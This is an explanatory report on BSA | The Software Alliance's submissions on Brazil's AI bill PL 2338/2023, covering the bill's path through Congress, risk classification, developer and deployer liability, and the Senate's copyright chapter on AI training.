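# BSA | The Software Alliance's submissions on Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023)

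## What is BSA, and what did it file on Brazil's AI bill?

BSA | The Software Alliance is a Washington-based trade association that lobbies governments on behalf of business software companies. Since 2022 it has tried to influence Brazil's proposed general law on artificial intelligence. The bill, PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or "bill"), would set extra requirements for AI systems that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. It would also have Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, coordinate AI oversight, and require payment to rights holders whose works go into commercial AI systems. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. Two years later, it still appears to be pending in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies.

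### Members and business

BSA listed 37 members in a footnote to its first filing on Brazilian AI legislation, *Comentários da BSA à Comissão de Juristas do Senado Brasileiro* (Da Silva, 2022). They included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP, Adobe, Cisco and Zoom, and less familiar makers of engineering and design software such as Bentley Systems and PTC. Google, Meta and Apple were not on the list.

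Most of these companies make their money by selling to other organisations. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023, BSA (2023) described itself as the leading advocate for the "enterprise software industry", meaning the firms whose programs run payrolls, customer records, databases and factory design. Some members are exceptions, since Intel makes chips, and Microsoft, Adobe and Dropbox also sell to consumers. But the typical member supplies a tool that a bank, a hospital or a ministry uses on its own customers, patients or citizens. BSA's members therefore have a direct stake in how a law divides responsibility between the developer of an AI system (the organisation that designs and builds it) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

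The association's country manager in Brazil in 2022, Antonio Eduardo Mendes da Silva, known as Pitanga, signed the first filing from São Paulo. The association still called itself BSA | The Software Alliance in October 2024, but by January 2025 it was using the name Business Software Alliance.

### The bill's path through Congress

In 2022 the president of the Senate appointed a Jurists' Committee, a group of legal experts, to help the Senate prepare a substitute text (a full redraft) for the AI bills it already had. One of these, PL 21/2020, had passed the Chamber in 2021. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the committee. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced its draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. The Senate announced on 12 May that it would analyse the bill, according to DataGuidance's *Brazil*.

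A temporary Senate committee on AI, the CTIA, then took over. It had up to 120 days to examine the bills connected with the jurists' final report, as Senator Marcos Pontes stated while chairing its tenth meeting on 25 October 2023 (Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), the official transcript). Its work continued for more than a year after that meeting.

Eduardo Gomes, the committee's rapporteur (the legislator who writes its report and proposed text), redrafted the bill in April, July and November 2024. His preliminary text of 24 April combined ten bills, including PL 2338/2023. Developers, jurists and experts had until 9 May, about two weeks, to send contributions, according to *Senate Commission Presents Substitute for Artificial Intelligence Act*, a note by the Brazilian law firm KLA Advogados.

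Those who wanted a strict law saw the November redraft as the softest of the later changes. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* reports that on 28 November Gomes moved away from tougher duties for high-risk activities and removed protections for workers at the request of the National Confederation of Industry. Data Privacy Brasil, which campaigns for digital rights, also describes the new text as conciliatory towards private interests, a critic's judgement that is less concrete than the removal of the worker protections.

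The full Senate voted twelve days later, on 10 December. According to the Senate's official record, senators filed amendments 243 and 244 that same day, and party leaders requested a special debate on the bill.

The bill has moved much more slowly in the Chamber, where it arrived in March 2025. On 7 April the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, announced that Luisa Canziani would chair a Special Committee on the bill and that Aguinaldo Ribeiro would be the rapporteur. Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* cites this announcement in a plea for more openness in the committee's work. The committee began on 20 May and had ten plenary sessions to deliver its opinion, according to Brownpipe's *Comissão da Câmara avança na regulamentação da inteligência artificial*. In September the law firm Covington told clients in *Brazilian Government Opens Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Related Patent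 Applications* (2025) that it still expected a vote by the end of 2025.

That vote did not take place. In March 2026 Brazil's internet steering committee, CGI.br, asked the Chamber to leave enough time between the publication of Ribeiro's substitute text and the final vote for different parts of society to respond. Ribeiro had still not finished the text in June, when Motta ruled out an immediate vote, as reported in Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta also said any progress would depend on first holding talks with the Senate, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Such talks are practical because when the Chamber amends a bill that started in the Senate, the bill goes back to the senators, who can accept or reject the changes.

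By mid-July, the vote had been postponed until after the October general elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) argues that the delay left companies in a regulatory vacuum. Interspace Music, a music news site, relays an Agência Brasil report of 9 August 2026 that the Special Committee had not met since November 2025. At a debate covered in Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026), experts and government representatives wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation.

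As of early December 2026, PL 2338/2023 appears to be still pending in the Chamber of Deputies, since no report of a vote has turned up. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) placed it there on 5 November, after the elections. The deputies have since passed a different technology bill, on competition in digital markets, which Motta celebrated on 3 December (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*).

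### The paper of May 2022

BSA made its first filing a year before the bill existed. On 30 May 2022, Da Silva emailed the Jurists' Committee, addressing Villas Bôas Cueva as its president, and attached a six-page paper dated 26 May. The jurists had not yet produced a draft, and BSA was trying to influence what they would write. Da Silva closed by asking the committee to publish its draft for public comment before sending it to the Senate.

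The paper makes five recommendations. BSA wanted regulation that built on existing law, focused on high-risk uses and varied with context. It also wanted duties to reflect the different roles of developers and deployers. The other three recommendations concerned international standards, tools against bias, and data, including a copyright exception for AI development.

BSA urged Brazil to keep its rules compatible with those of other countries and to follow the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, arguing that Brazilian companies need access to foreign markets. It also pointed to technical standards that the ISO and the IEEE were then preparing. Compatible rules would suit BSA's own members too, since they sell the same products in many countries. BSA noted in the paper that many of the AI systems used in Brazil come from abroad and reach their users through cloud computing.

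In its recommendation on bias, BSA asked the Brazilian government to draw on BSA's own framework, *Confronting Bias*, when writing guidance for businesses. *Confronting Bias*, published in June 2021, gives companies a method for assessing the impact of an AI system and looking for unfair treatment at each stage of the system's life. It covers technical tools and corporate governance, such as who in a company should be responsible for what. If the government had agreed, an industry association would have supplied much of the material for official advice to its own industry.

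Besides addressing copyright, BSA made two requests about data. It asked the jurists to recognise the importance of moving data across borders and to prohibit localisation requirements, which force data to stay within a country. BSA argued that developers train AI systems on data, and run them on servers, from many places, and that Brazilian developers depend on such transfers as much as foreign ones do. It also wanted the government to open its non-sensitive data to everyone. For example, a delivery company's AI system could plan better routes using public records of traffic, weather patterns and police notices about events.

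BSA also published the paper. Its summary page, BSA's *Brazil* (2022), is dated 30 May 2022 and contains a one-sentence greeting with links to the document. The English version, BSA (2022), differs from the Portuguese version the Senate received. It is dated "XXXX 2022", has no name at the end, and omits both the request for public comment on the draft and a paragraph in which Da Silva asked the jurists to endorse fault-based liability. In the English version, BSA congratulates the committee for acknowledging the importance of data transfers, while in the Portuguese version it asks the committee to acknowledge it. The Portuguese version is therefore better evidence of what BSA requested of the Senate.

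The English and Portuguese versions contain the same mistake. In the section on international standards, BSA mentions Brazil's "own AI Ethics Framework" and notes that its makers drew on the work of the OECD and the European Union, which BSA calls encouraging in the English version. The sentence's two footnotes link to Australian government pages about Australia's AI ethics framework, which dates from November 2019. The Portuguese version has translated footnote titles but the same Australian links.

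The obvious explanation is that BSA adapted a submission it had first written for Australia. The English version contains smaller signs of this. Some passages use British spelling ("organisations", "minimise") and others American ("modernize"), which is strange for a Washington association writing to Brazilians. The copyright section is numbered 5, although it follows items 1 and 2. These signs are not proof, since a drafter may have pasted the wrong links into a text written for Brazil, and several people with different habits may have worked on it. An Australian submission with the same sentences would settle the question. Associations that write to many governments commonly reuse text, and a reused recommendation can still be sound. But the footnotes suggest that nobody checked this part of the paper closely against Brazilian circumstances.

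### The letter of October 2024 and later submissions

BSA wrote to the CTIA on 18 October 2024, this time in response to a bill. Far less is known about this letter than about the 2022 paper. BSA's summary page, *Brazil* (2024), contains a single sentence thanking the committee for the chance to comment on the substitute text in its latest interim report. The page links to a PDF and a Portuguese translation, but no copy of the letter has turned up in either language. BSA was probably responding to the July text, which was Gomes's most recent redraft at that point.

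BSA's requests in October 2024 therefore remain unknown. Its 2022 positions are not a reliable guide to them, because the bill had since gone through several versions, generative AI had become a mass product, and BSA may have dropped some demands and added others. Gomes published his softer redraft 41 days after the date of the letter, but this timing is weak evidence of what BSA requested, because other groups were lobbying him in the same weeks. The one request that Data Privacy Brasil connects with a specific change came from the industrial confederation.

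BSA also made two submissions to the ANPD, in October 2024 and on 20 January 2025, about the agency's own regulation, which is a separate process from the bill. BSA's *Brazil* (2025), the summary page for the second submission, describes it as a response to a public consultation on AI and data protection. The agency can issue rules under Brazil's existing data protection law, whatever Congress does about AI. Still, BSA had reason to care about its relations with the ANPD, since by January 2025 the Senate had passed the bill, which would put the agency at the centre of AI oversight.

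No BSA filing with the Chamber of Deputies has turned up for 2025 or 2026. BSA's web page on AI policy includes items from as late as August 2026, so the association is still active on the subject. It may have written to Ribeiro or met his staff without publishing anything, or worked through other business groups.

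## How did BSA want risks classified and duties divided?

In the first two recommendations of its 2022 paper, BSA argued that Brazil should regulate only high-risk uses of AI and give each duty to the company best able to reduce the risk. The requests in BSA's October 2024 letter are unknown, so the 2022 paper is its only text on the Brazilian law that can be compared with what the Senate passed.

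### BSA's argument in 2022

BSA argued that the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on internet rights, and the LGPD, its data protection law, already addressed many worries about AI. It wanted legislators to review existing law first and consider new rules for AI where they found "a demonstrated gap". In that review, they should make sure that people had the same protection whether a person or a machine made a decision, and that companies could tell how existing rules applied to AI. BSA also wanted agencies that supervise particular industries to review their own rules, in consultation with the private sector.

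The idea of equal protection could justify more new law than BSA seemed to want. A ban on lending discrimination can cover both human and automated decisions, but an applicant will find it harder to enforce if nobody outside the bank can see how the software reached its result.

Where new rules were necessary, BSA wanted them to target particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The same language model can summarise a meeting or help decide who gets a hospital bed, and a mistake is far more dangerous in the second case because it can kill. BSA's examples of high-risk uses were those that could have legal consequences for a person's life, such as decisions on credit or government services, and those that carried a significant risk of physical harm. It argued that heavy rules for the many systems with little or no risk would only hold back innovation.

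For high-risk uses, BSA preferred impact assessments to technical requirements. In an impact assessment, a company identifies a system's risks, estimates the potential harm and records its response, as BSA (2024) explained in a letter on a Colorado AI bill. BSA reasoned that the right safeguards depend on the system and its setting, so a single technical rule would suit some systems badly. In the 2022 paper, BSA asked only for "incentives" to carry out assessments, which is weaker than a legal duty. A company that assesses itself also has a reason to be lenient, and a regulator can correct for this only if it sees the results.

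BSA wanted each duty, and the liability attached to it, to fall on the party "best positioned to both identify and efficiently mitigate the risk of harm". This is similar to what economists who study law call the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Making that party liable for the accident gives it a reason to prevent it.

BSA argued that the deployer of a general-purpose tool, who is the developer's customer, is usually in the best position to deal with its risks. The customer chooses what to use the tool for and how, and the developer often cannot know exactly what its customers do with it.

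This works well for risks that come from the use, such as a hospital applying a tool to patients it does not suit, but less well for faults in the model itself. If a model consistently scores people from poor districts too low, its developer can examine the training data and correct the fault for every customer at once, while each customer can only try to detect it from outside. BSA partly allowed for this, writing that the division of duties would vary with the system and with who decided how the underlying model was trained.

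In the Portuguese version, Da Silva went further on liability, asking the jurists to endorse fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*), under which a person seeking compensation normally has to show that the defendant did something wrong. PL 21/2020, the bill the Chamber had passed in 2021, took the same approach. He argued that it would let courts decide case by case which company could best have foreseen and reduced the risk.

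BSA's members would gain from these proposals, since placing duties on deployers moves work and legal risk from the members to their customers. The gain is limited because the members also use AI in their own businesses, which would make them deployers too, and because customers may refuse to buy a tool if they must answer for faults they cannot inspect. The members' interests are a reason to look carefully at BSA's claim that deployers are best placed to control the risk, though those interests do not make the claim wrong.

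### The Senate's scheme

The jurists did not follow BSA on liability. The bill introduced in May 2023 would have made companies strictly liable for damage from systems of high or excessive risk, so they would have had to pay even if they had done nothing wrong. For other systems, it would have presumed the company to be at fault unless the company proved otherwise, according to the law firm Campos Thomaz's memorandum *Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023). The bill had 45 articles, while PL 21/2020, which BSA had cited with approval, had ten, as Gomes (2024) noted in a committee report. It also required companies to report serious incidents and the authorities to keep a public database of high-risk AI.

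The text the Senate passed in December 2024 keeps the two risk categories, and its Article 13 bans uses of excessive risk. According to a chart of the approved version, Campos Thomaz's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these include autonomous weapons, systems that exploit personal vulnerabilities, the making of child sexual abuse material and personality analysis to predict crime. The digital rights coalition Direitos na Rede (2025) reads the list as allowing additions but not removals. BSA's 2022 paper does not propose banning any uses.

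High-risk uses are legal under the bill but carry extra duties. The list in article 14 begins with safety devices in critical infrastructure, such as traffic control and water and electricity networks, according to an amendment to the substitute text in the Senado Federal's records. The bill also places heavier duties on AI in the public sector. CGI.br notes that systems that are not high-risk, generative or general-purpose have few obligations. This is close to what BSA wanted for ordinary business software.

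A company determines its system's risk category through a preliminary assessment. The 2023 bill required developers to classify their own systems. The coalition Direitos na Rede, commenting on the Senate's text in 2025, asked for the assessment in article 12 to be mandatory, which implies that the Senate had left companies some choice. If the assessment is voluntary, the Senate came close to BSA's idea of incentives, but a company that never assesses its system may never discover that it has extra duties. The coalition also feared that large groups could avoid their legal duties by letting other companies develop high-risk systems and then buying those companies.

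The bill divides companies into developers, distributors and deployers. In 2022 BSA had described two roles, though it wrote of "at least two". The bill's division does not settle which duties each role carries. In June 2024 Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed amending article 25 so that suppliers or developers would carry out the algorithmic impact assessment of a high-risk system. His wording leaves out deployers, to whom BSA wanted to give much of this work.

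The July 2024 text of the bill regulates general-purpose and generative AI separately, according to an opinion by IAB, the institute of Brazilian lawyers, which calls the text a model of extreme complexity. BSA opposed a similar rule in Colorado. In an April 2024 letter, it asked legislators there to delete a section on developers of general-purpose models because the section singled out a technology regardless of risk.

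The Senate adopted several liability regimes instead of the single fault-based rule BSA had requested, according to *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence Bill by the Brazilian Senate*, a summary by the law firm Dannemann Siemsen. The industry federation FIEMG (2025) notes that the approved text also includes full reparation for damage among its principles. Fines can reach R$50 million or 2% of turnover.

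### Changes between July and December 2024

Most of the reported changes between the two texts moved the bill towards BSA's position. DataGuidance lists the main ones in the 28 November version: Gomes narrowed the law's scope, removed the term "large-scale" from the criteria for high risk, tied duties for general-purpose AI to systemic risk, and gave sectoral regulators a larger role.

The larger role for sector regulators fits BSA's paper best. BSA had wanted these agencies to judge whether their existing rules were enough, and PL 21/2020 would have left AI regulation to them. The change could make the rules better suited to each industry. It could also produce different standards for similar systems, which BSA's members might come to regret because they sell to many industries.

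Removing "large-scale" from the criteria is also consistent with BSA's view that risk depends on use. A spelling checker isn't dangerous just because it has fifty million users. But scale matters when a system makes mistakes about people, because a fault in a widely sold tool can harm many of them before anyone notices.

Gomes's approach to general-purpose AI only partly matched BSA's. It linked the duties to systemic risk, which usually means harm that could spread widely because a model is very powerful or many other systems depend on it. This spares developers of lesser models. But the test still depends on the model rather than on what a customer does with it, so it conflicts with BSA's principle of regulating uses.

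According to the news outlet Brasil de Fato, Gomes also removed two provisions on the integrity of information at the opposition's request before the committee voted on 5 December. One would have made risks to the integrity of information, freedom of expression, the democratic process and political pluralism a factor in deciding whether a system was high-risk. The other, article 31, placed a duty on developers before they released a system commercially. Both cuts fit BSA's 2022 position, since a flood of false news stories has no legal effect on a particular person and rarely causes physical injury. BSA's two examples of high risk were so narrow that a system could damage an election without matching either. An expert quoted in the article thought the cuts might make little difference because the integrity of information remained among the bill's founding principles.

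These accounts cover the changes their writers considered most important, and smaller edits to individual articles may have had the opposite effect. The text that passed kept the bans, the separate rules for general-purpose AI and the fines.

### Example: a bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a Brazilian bank buys a tool that scores loan applicants. A local software company built the tool on a general-purpose language model from a foreign company. The bank refuses a loan to a woman who has always paid her debts, and she suspects that the tool lowered her score because of where she lives.

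BSA used almost the same case in its Colorado letter, where its example of a deployer is a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. The letter also lists eligibility for credit as a high-risk use. The Brazilian bill is harder to apply because much depends on whether article 14 covers credit scoring. Idec (2024), a Brazilian consumers' association, told Gomes in May 2024 that credit scoring should count as high-risk, which suggests that the April draft did not clearly include it.

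| | BSA's proposal | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | As deployer, assesses the tool's impact, decides how staff oversee it and handles complaints | Deployer, with extra duties if credit scoring is high-risk |
| Software company | As developer of the tool, assesses its design and tells the bank about the training data | Developer, with extra duties if credit scoring is high-risk |
| Foreign model company | Has few duties connected with lending, since it does not know about this use | Subject to the rules on general-purpose AI, with duties that depend on systemic risk |
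| Refused applicant | Must show that a company was at fault | Has a claim under one of several liability regimes |

The BSA column combines the 2022 paper with the Colorado letter, which gives more detail on what each company can do. If the bank had built the tool itself, BSA would treat it as both developer and deployer, and the bank could share the work only with the foreign company.

If credit scoring is not on the Senate's list, the Senate text is less strict on credit than BSA's own 2022 proposal, which named it as a high-risk use. But BSA also tried to narrow this category in Colorado. It wanted the definition of an important decision to cover only whether a person gets something such as a loan, and asked legislators to delete the words on cost and terms. With that wording, the law would cover a bank that refused the woman credit, but not one that accepted her and used the same score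 to charge her twice the usual interest.

### Idec's objection

Idec asked Gomes for strict and joint liability for all AI systems. Joint liability means an injured person can claim the full amount from any of the companies involved, which then divide the cost among themselves. Idec argued that these companies have unequal information and that deployers are vulnerable.

BSA stressed that developers do not know how customers use a tool, but Idec objects that deployers do not know enough about the tool they are using. In the example, the bank knows whom it refused and why it bought the software, but the foreign company knows what went into the model and how it performed in tests. A small bank may also have to accept a contract in which the supplier excludes its own liability. The bank would then bear most of the cost of faults it could neither see nor repair.

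The refused applicant has even less information than the bank. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, told Colorado's senators in April 2024 that people often do not know when AI is evaluating them, let alone how. Under BSA's rule, she would have to discover that the bank used the tool, show that it treated her unfairly and prove that one of three companies had been careless. The evidence for each step is in the companies' files. For Da Silva, one advantage of fault-based liability was that a court could work out who was best placed to prevent the harm, but somebody must first bring the case to court. BSA also welcomed the fact that the Colorado bill gave individuals no right to sue under it and left enforcement to the state's attorney general.

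Brazil's consumer code may already help her, because it generally makes suppliers of defective services liable without proof of fault, and courts apply it to banks. Since BSA wants to rely on existing law, it has to accept this rule too.

Idec's proposal also has drawbacks. A foreign company could have to pay for harm caused by a use it had never heard of or had even forbidden in its contract. The richest company in the chain would attract most of the claims, whether or not it could have prevented the harm, and some suppliers might raise prices or avoid Brazilian customers. Strict liability for every AI system would also cover much low-risk software, where BSA's case for restraint is strongest.

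The presumption of fault in the 2023 bill was a compromise between the two. It kept fault as the test but made the company prove, using its own records, that it had acted properly. In a case like the bank's, this would answer the objection about evidence without making a careful developer pay for someone else's mistake. It would not help people who never learn that AI was involved, so it would also need a duty to inform them.

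### BSA's position in 2026

BSA still holds the main views of its 2022 paper. BSA (2026) again asked for rules that depend on the risk of a use and the role of the company, this time in a letter about federal legislation sent to the leaders of the US Senate's commerce committee on 10 July 2026. It gave budget forecasting as an example of a low-risk use, and said that running critical infrastructure and deciding who qualifies for important opportunities raised greater concerns.

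It has added a third role, the integrator, which modifies a system after the developer builds it and before the deployer uses it. This fixes a gap in the 2022 scheme, which had no separate role for the software company in the bank example. That company didn't make the underlying model or decide on any loans, but it probably had more influence on the scores than anyone else.

BSA's view of general-purpose models has changed more. In April 2024 it opposed Colorado's separate duties for their developers. By July 2026 it accepted that special rules may be appropriate for frontier models, the most advanced ones, if they pose material risks to national security. It meant models that could give expert help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or in carrying out advanced cyberattacks. It wanted a high threshold of computing power and a test of what the model can do, so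 that the rules would not cover other models. Such rules apply to a model because of its abilities, before any customer has chosen a use for it. BSA's 2026 membership list includes OpenAI and Cohere, which develop general-purpose models and were not on the 2022 list.

BSA remains wary of oversight and liability. In the July letter, it opposed routine reporting and wanted regulators to request documents only where a company may have broken the law. Regulators would then seldom see an impact assessment before something had gone wrong. In *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime in SB 827* (2026), BSA also objected to the liability rules in a Maryland chatbot bill.

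The July letter is about American law and does not show what BSA would ask of Brazil's deputies. But BSA's new view on frontier models, as expressed in the letter, is closer to the Senate's text, in which the duties for general-purpose AI also depend on the model's risk. BSA would still disagree with the text about which risks count, since systemic risk can include harms unrelated to weapons or cyberattacks.

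## What did BSA want on copyright, and what did the Senate pass?

In 2022 BSA asked Brazil to let companies copy works for AI training without the copyright holder's permission. The bill the Senate passed would allow this mainly for non-commercial work by institutions such as universities and libraries, and would require other developers to pay.

### Why training raises a copyright question

Developers train a model on large collections of text, images or code. They copy the material onto their own computers, clean it and split it into small pieces called tokens, making further copies as they do. Copyright gives the owner of a work control over copying, so these steps may need permission even if nobody reads the copies.

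An American court can excuse such copying as fair use, after weighing factors including its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Brazil has no such general rule. Its 1998 copyright law lists specific exceptions, and AI training is not among them. Marcos Alves de Souza, the culture ministry's secretary for copyright, believes that unauthorised training breaks at least seven provisions of that law. At a hearing of Congress's Social Communication Council on 3 August 2026, he counted mining, tokenising and adding works to a database as separate violations, according to the Senado Federal transcript. A court might be more lenient, because Brazil's Superior Court has tended to interpret copyright exceptions flexibly, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*.

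### BSA's request in 2022

BSA wanted an explicit exception for copies made in machine learning. It argued that the public never sees these copies, and that developers in countries without fair use cannot be sure that making them is legal.

BSA's example was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type. GitHub trained the underlying model on a large amount of publicly available open-source code. BSA did not mention that GitHub belongs to Microsoft, one of its members. The example also favours BSA's case, because open-source programmers have already agreed to let others copy their code, though often on conditions such as being credited, while a newspaper that charges for its articles has not.

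BSA described exceptions of this kind as an emerging international norm and named Japan, Singapore and the European Union as models, though their rules differ. Japan allows commercial training and requires payment only when protected works appear in the system's output, according to The Rio Times. The EU also allows commercial text and data mining (computer analysis of large collections of works), but copyright holders can opt out.

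BSA's paper left out the EU opt-out, which lets a publisher such as a newspaper refuse to have its work mined. A jurist who relied on the paper might have thought that European companies could mine whatever they found. The opt-out may be hard to use, however. Souza said that some publishers who opted out had then disappeared from search rankings, so others hesitated to do the same.

### US rulings on fair use

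BSA also told the jurists that in the United States, copies made for AI analysis or research "are considered a fair use". When it wrote this, no American court had decided whether training an AI model was fair use. The first rulings came in 2025, and courts have since disagreed.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. BSA (2026) cited both rulings in a letter of 1 June 2026 against AB 412, a California bill on disclosing the copyrighted works used in training. BSA acknowledged that building a library of pirated books might not be fair use, but did not mention that the judge in *Kadrey* expected such training to be illegal in many cases.

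Courts, however, rejected the fair use defence of ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. A federal district court in Delaware did so in February 2025. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, also held on 29 September 2026 that the copying was not fair use, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The appeals court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the law on chatbots remains unsettled. But ROSS's tool was specialised business software, which is closer than a chatbot to what most BSA members sell.

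BSA's 2022 statement was too confident, and the ROSS rulings contradict it for at least one kind of AI. BSA was more careful in its AB 412 letter, where it called computational analysis "likely" to be fair use and asked legislators to give the courts time.

### The Senate's copyright chapter

The chapter has five articles, 62 to 66. Gandelman (2026) reproduced them in full in *Indicação 76/2026* for the lawyers' institute IAB, whose copyright committee she chairs.

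Article 62 requires developers that use protected works to publish a summary of them on an accessible website, subject to trade secrets and later regulations. The duty covers every stage from mining and training to testing and use. The summaries' usefulness will depend on those regulations. Sérgio Branco, a director of the Rio research institute ITS, told the August hearing that a complete list of works would be impossible because many have no title or share one with others. He thought developers should name the databases they use.

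The exception in Article 63 lets scientific, research and educational organisations, museums, public archives and libraries mine works to research and develop AI, if they have lawful access and no commercial purpose. They may use only what they need, must not compete with the normal sale of the works, and must store copies securely and delete them when they finish. The article excludes institutions linked to a for-profit supplier of AI systems, which prevents a company from training its models through a university linked to it. Companies get one exemption, for systems that fight copyright infringement.

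Journalism is missing from the list. Eduardo Gomes, the Senate rapporteur, had included it in an earlier version, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*. At the hearing, Luca Schirru, a specialist at the science information institute Ibict, asked for it to be restored. He cited the example of Aos Fatos, a fact-checking project that searches social networks and public sources for phrases common in false news.

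Under article 64, copyright holders can forbid the use of their works in AI development outside the cases in article 63. If they forbid it after training has finished, the company may still have to pay damages.

Article 65, the remuneration clause, requires anyone who uses protected works to mine data for, train or develop AI systems to pay the copyright holders. The holders can negotiate collectively or directly, and can choose to charge nothing. The payment must be reasonable and proportionate, taking into account the size of the AI company and how far its system's output competes with the originals, but the article sets no rates. Copyright holders living abroad receive payment only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection.

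The article does not limit this duty to commercial AI, though news reports often describe it that way. A volunteer group that gave its model away would apparently have to pay too, because it is not one of the institutions in article 63. Schirru complained that the bill has simpler rules for open models and small companies elsewhere but none in this chapter. A company's size can reduce the payment under article 65, but it does not remove the duty.

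The last article, 66, requires AI systems to respect people's rights over their own image and voice.

On 2 December 2024 Senator Mecias de Jesus filed amendment 161, a broader exception that would have let developers copy lawfully accessed works for "computational data analysis". Singapore's law, one of BSA's models, uses the same term. The committee rejected the amendment three days later; Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) does not list it among those accepted. Nothing connects BSA with the amendment beyond its similarity to BSA's request.

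### BSA's probable view of the chapter

The summary page of BSA's missing October 2024 letter, BSA (2024), does not mention copyright, so BSA's view of the chapter can only be inferred from the 2022 paper and the AB 412 letter.

BSA almost certainly dislikes article 65. Neither document discusses compulsory payment, but BSA argued in both that training should not normally need permission, and a company has little reason to pay for something it may do freely. The reciprocity rule makes the clause worse for BSA's American members. They also own copyrights, mostly in software, but probably could not collect payment in Brazil because American law requires no equivalent payment.

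BSA's position on letting copyright holders refuse AI training is closer to the Senate's than its 2022 paper suggests. In the AB 412 letter, BSA supported automated tools that let copyright holders keep a website out of training, similar to the instructions websites give search engines. But it wanted technology companies and copyright holders to agree on these tools voluntarily, while the Senate's Article 64 creates a legal right to refuse, with damages for companies that ignore it.

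Disclosure might be the easiest part for BSA to accept. BSA opposed AB 412 partly because California already had a law, AB 2013, that requires developers to describe their training datasets, and BSA wanted the state to test that law first. A summary that protects trade secrets is closer to what AB 2013 requires than to the detailed documentation BSA opposed.

### Example: a model trained on news articles

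Suppose a company in São Paulo collects two million Portuguese-language news articles from open websites and trains a model on them. It sells the model to banks as an assistant that answers questions about current events.

BSA's proposed exception would let the company make its training copies without asking or paying the newspapers. Under the EU model, the company would have to leave out newspapers that had opted out. BSA's exception would cover only copies made during machine learning, so a newspaper could still sue if the assistant reproduced its articles.

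Under the Senate text, the company cannot rely on article 63 because its purpose is commercial. It must publish a summary of its sources, leave out any newspaper that refuses, and then agree on a price with the others, either individually or through an association. The price should be higher than for a spelling checker trained on the same articles, because people may ask the assistant for the news instead of visiting the newspapers' websites.

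Some of the articles come from Portuguese newspapers in Lisbon, which can forbid their use but probably cannot charge for it, because EU rules give Brazilian newspapers no equivalent payment. This gives the company a reason to prefer Portuguese articles to Brazilian ones, even though the bill is meant partly to support Brazilian culture.

The payments might not reach the journalists either, because they go to whoever owns the copyright, which is often the newspaper. Copyright also protects an article's wording but not its facts. Branco noted that finding out the facts is the most expensive part of journalism, and an AI system can pass them on in other words.

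### The creators' campaign

Organisations from music, film, publishing, drama and journalism wrote to the senators on 8 April 2024, together with IAB and the copyright committee of the national bar. In the letter, which Pro-Música Brasil (2024) published, they complained that AI developers were taking works on a massive scale without permission and devaluing the originals. They wanted copyright holders to have the right to consent, to control how developers used their works, and to be paid. They preferred no new exceptions, and said that any the Senate created should never cover commercial training. They also asked for strict liability for AI developers.

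Paulo Rosa, president of Pro-Música Brasil, which represents record companies, later wrote in the group's *Mercado fonográfico defende a criatividade humana* that Gomes had accepted the letter's suggestions. He wrote this before the vote and had a reason to claim success. The final text supports much of his claim, since it requires payment and disclosure and keeps commercial training out of the main exception. But the organisations had asked for a requirement to get permission in advance, while article 64 only lets copyright holders forbid a use. At the August hearing, Marina Pita, an official in the president's communications secretariat, described the government's preferred model as one in which everyone is included and gets paid unless they negotiate separately. The Senate also did not adopt strict liability for all AI.

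At a Chamber of Deputies hearing in September 2025, Antônio Paulo da Silva Santos of the journalists' federation Fenaj also called for compulsory payment. He said Brazilian journalism had lost 10,982 formal jobs between 2013 and 2023, or 18% of the total. Generative AI cannot have caused most of this loss, because it became a mass product only at the end of the period, but the figures show that the profession was already weak.

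Souza had more direct evidence from a European Parliament study of Google's AI summaries. The share of searches that ended without a click rose from 56% in 2024 to almost 69% in May 2025, and visits to publishers' sites fell. These figures suggest AI answers can take readers from newspapers. But they measure the effect of a search product, and payment for training would not bring the readers back.

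### Would payment move training abroad?

A week before the vote, business associations wrote to the Senate committee about the copyright rules (Brasscom, *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil*, 2024). The industry often objects that companies will train their models abroad and sell them in Brazil. BSA gave California a similar warning about AB 412.

Branco said this would be legal because the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, applies the law of the country where a copyright holder seeks protection. If the São Paulo company trained its model in the United States, the newspapers would have to challenge the copying under American law, and might lose. Brazil would then have neither the payments nor the AI industry. He added that large companies could afford licences in Brazil, while start-ups might have to close.

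The reasoning is sound, but its supporters have offered little evidence of how large the effect is. In the AB 412 letter, BSA counted 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies in California but named none that had moved because of copyright rules. Schirru cited studies in which countries that make academics ask permission for data mining produce a smaller share of data-mining research. These findings support a generous research exception more than free commercial training. Electricity prices, taxes and the supply of chips also affect where companies train, and Brazil has been offering tax incentives for data centres.

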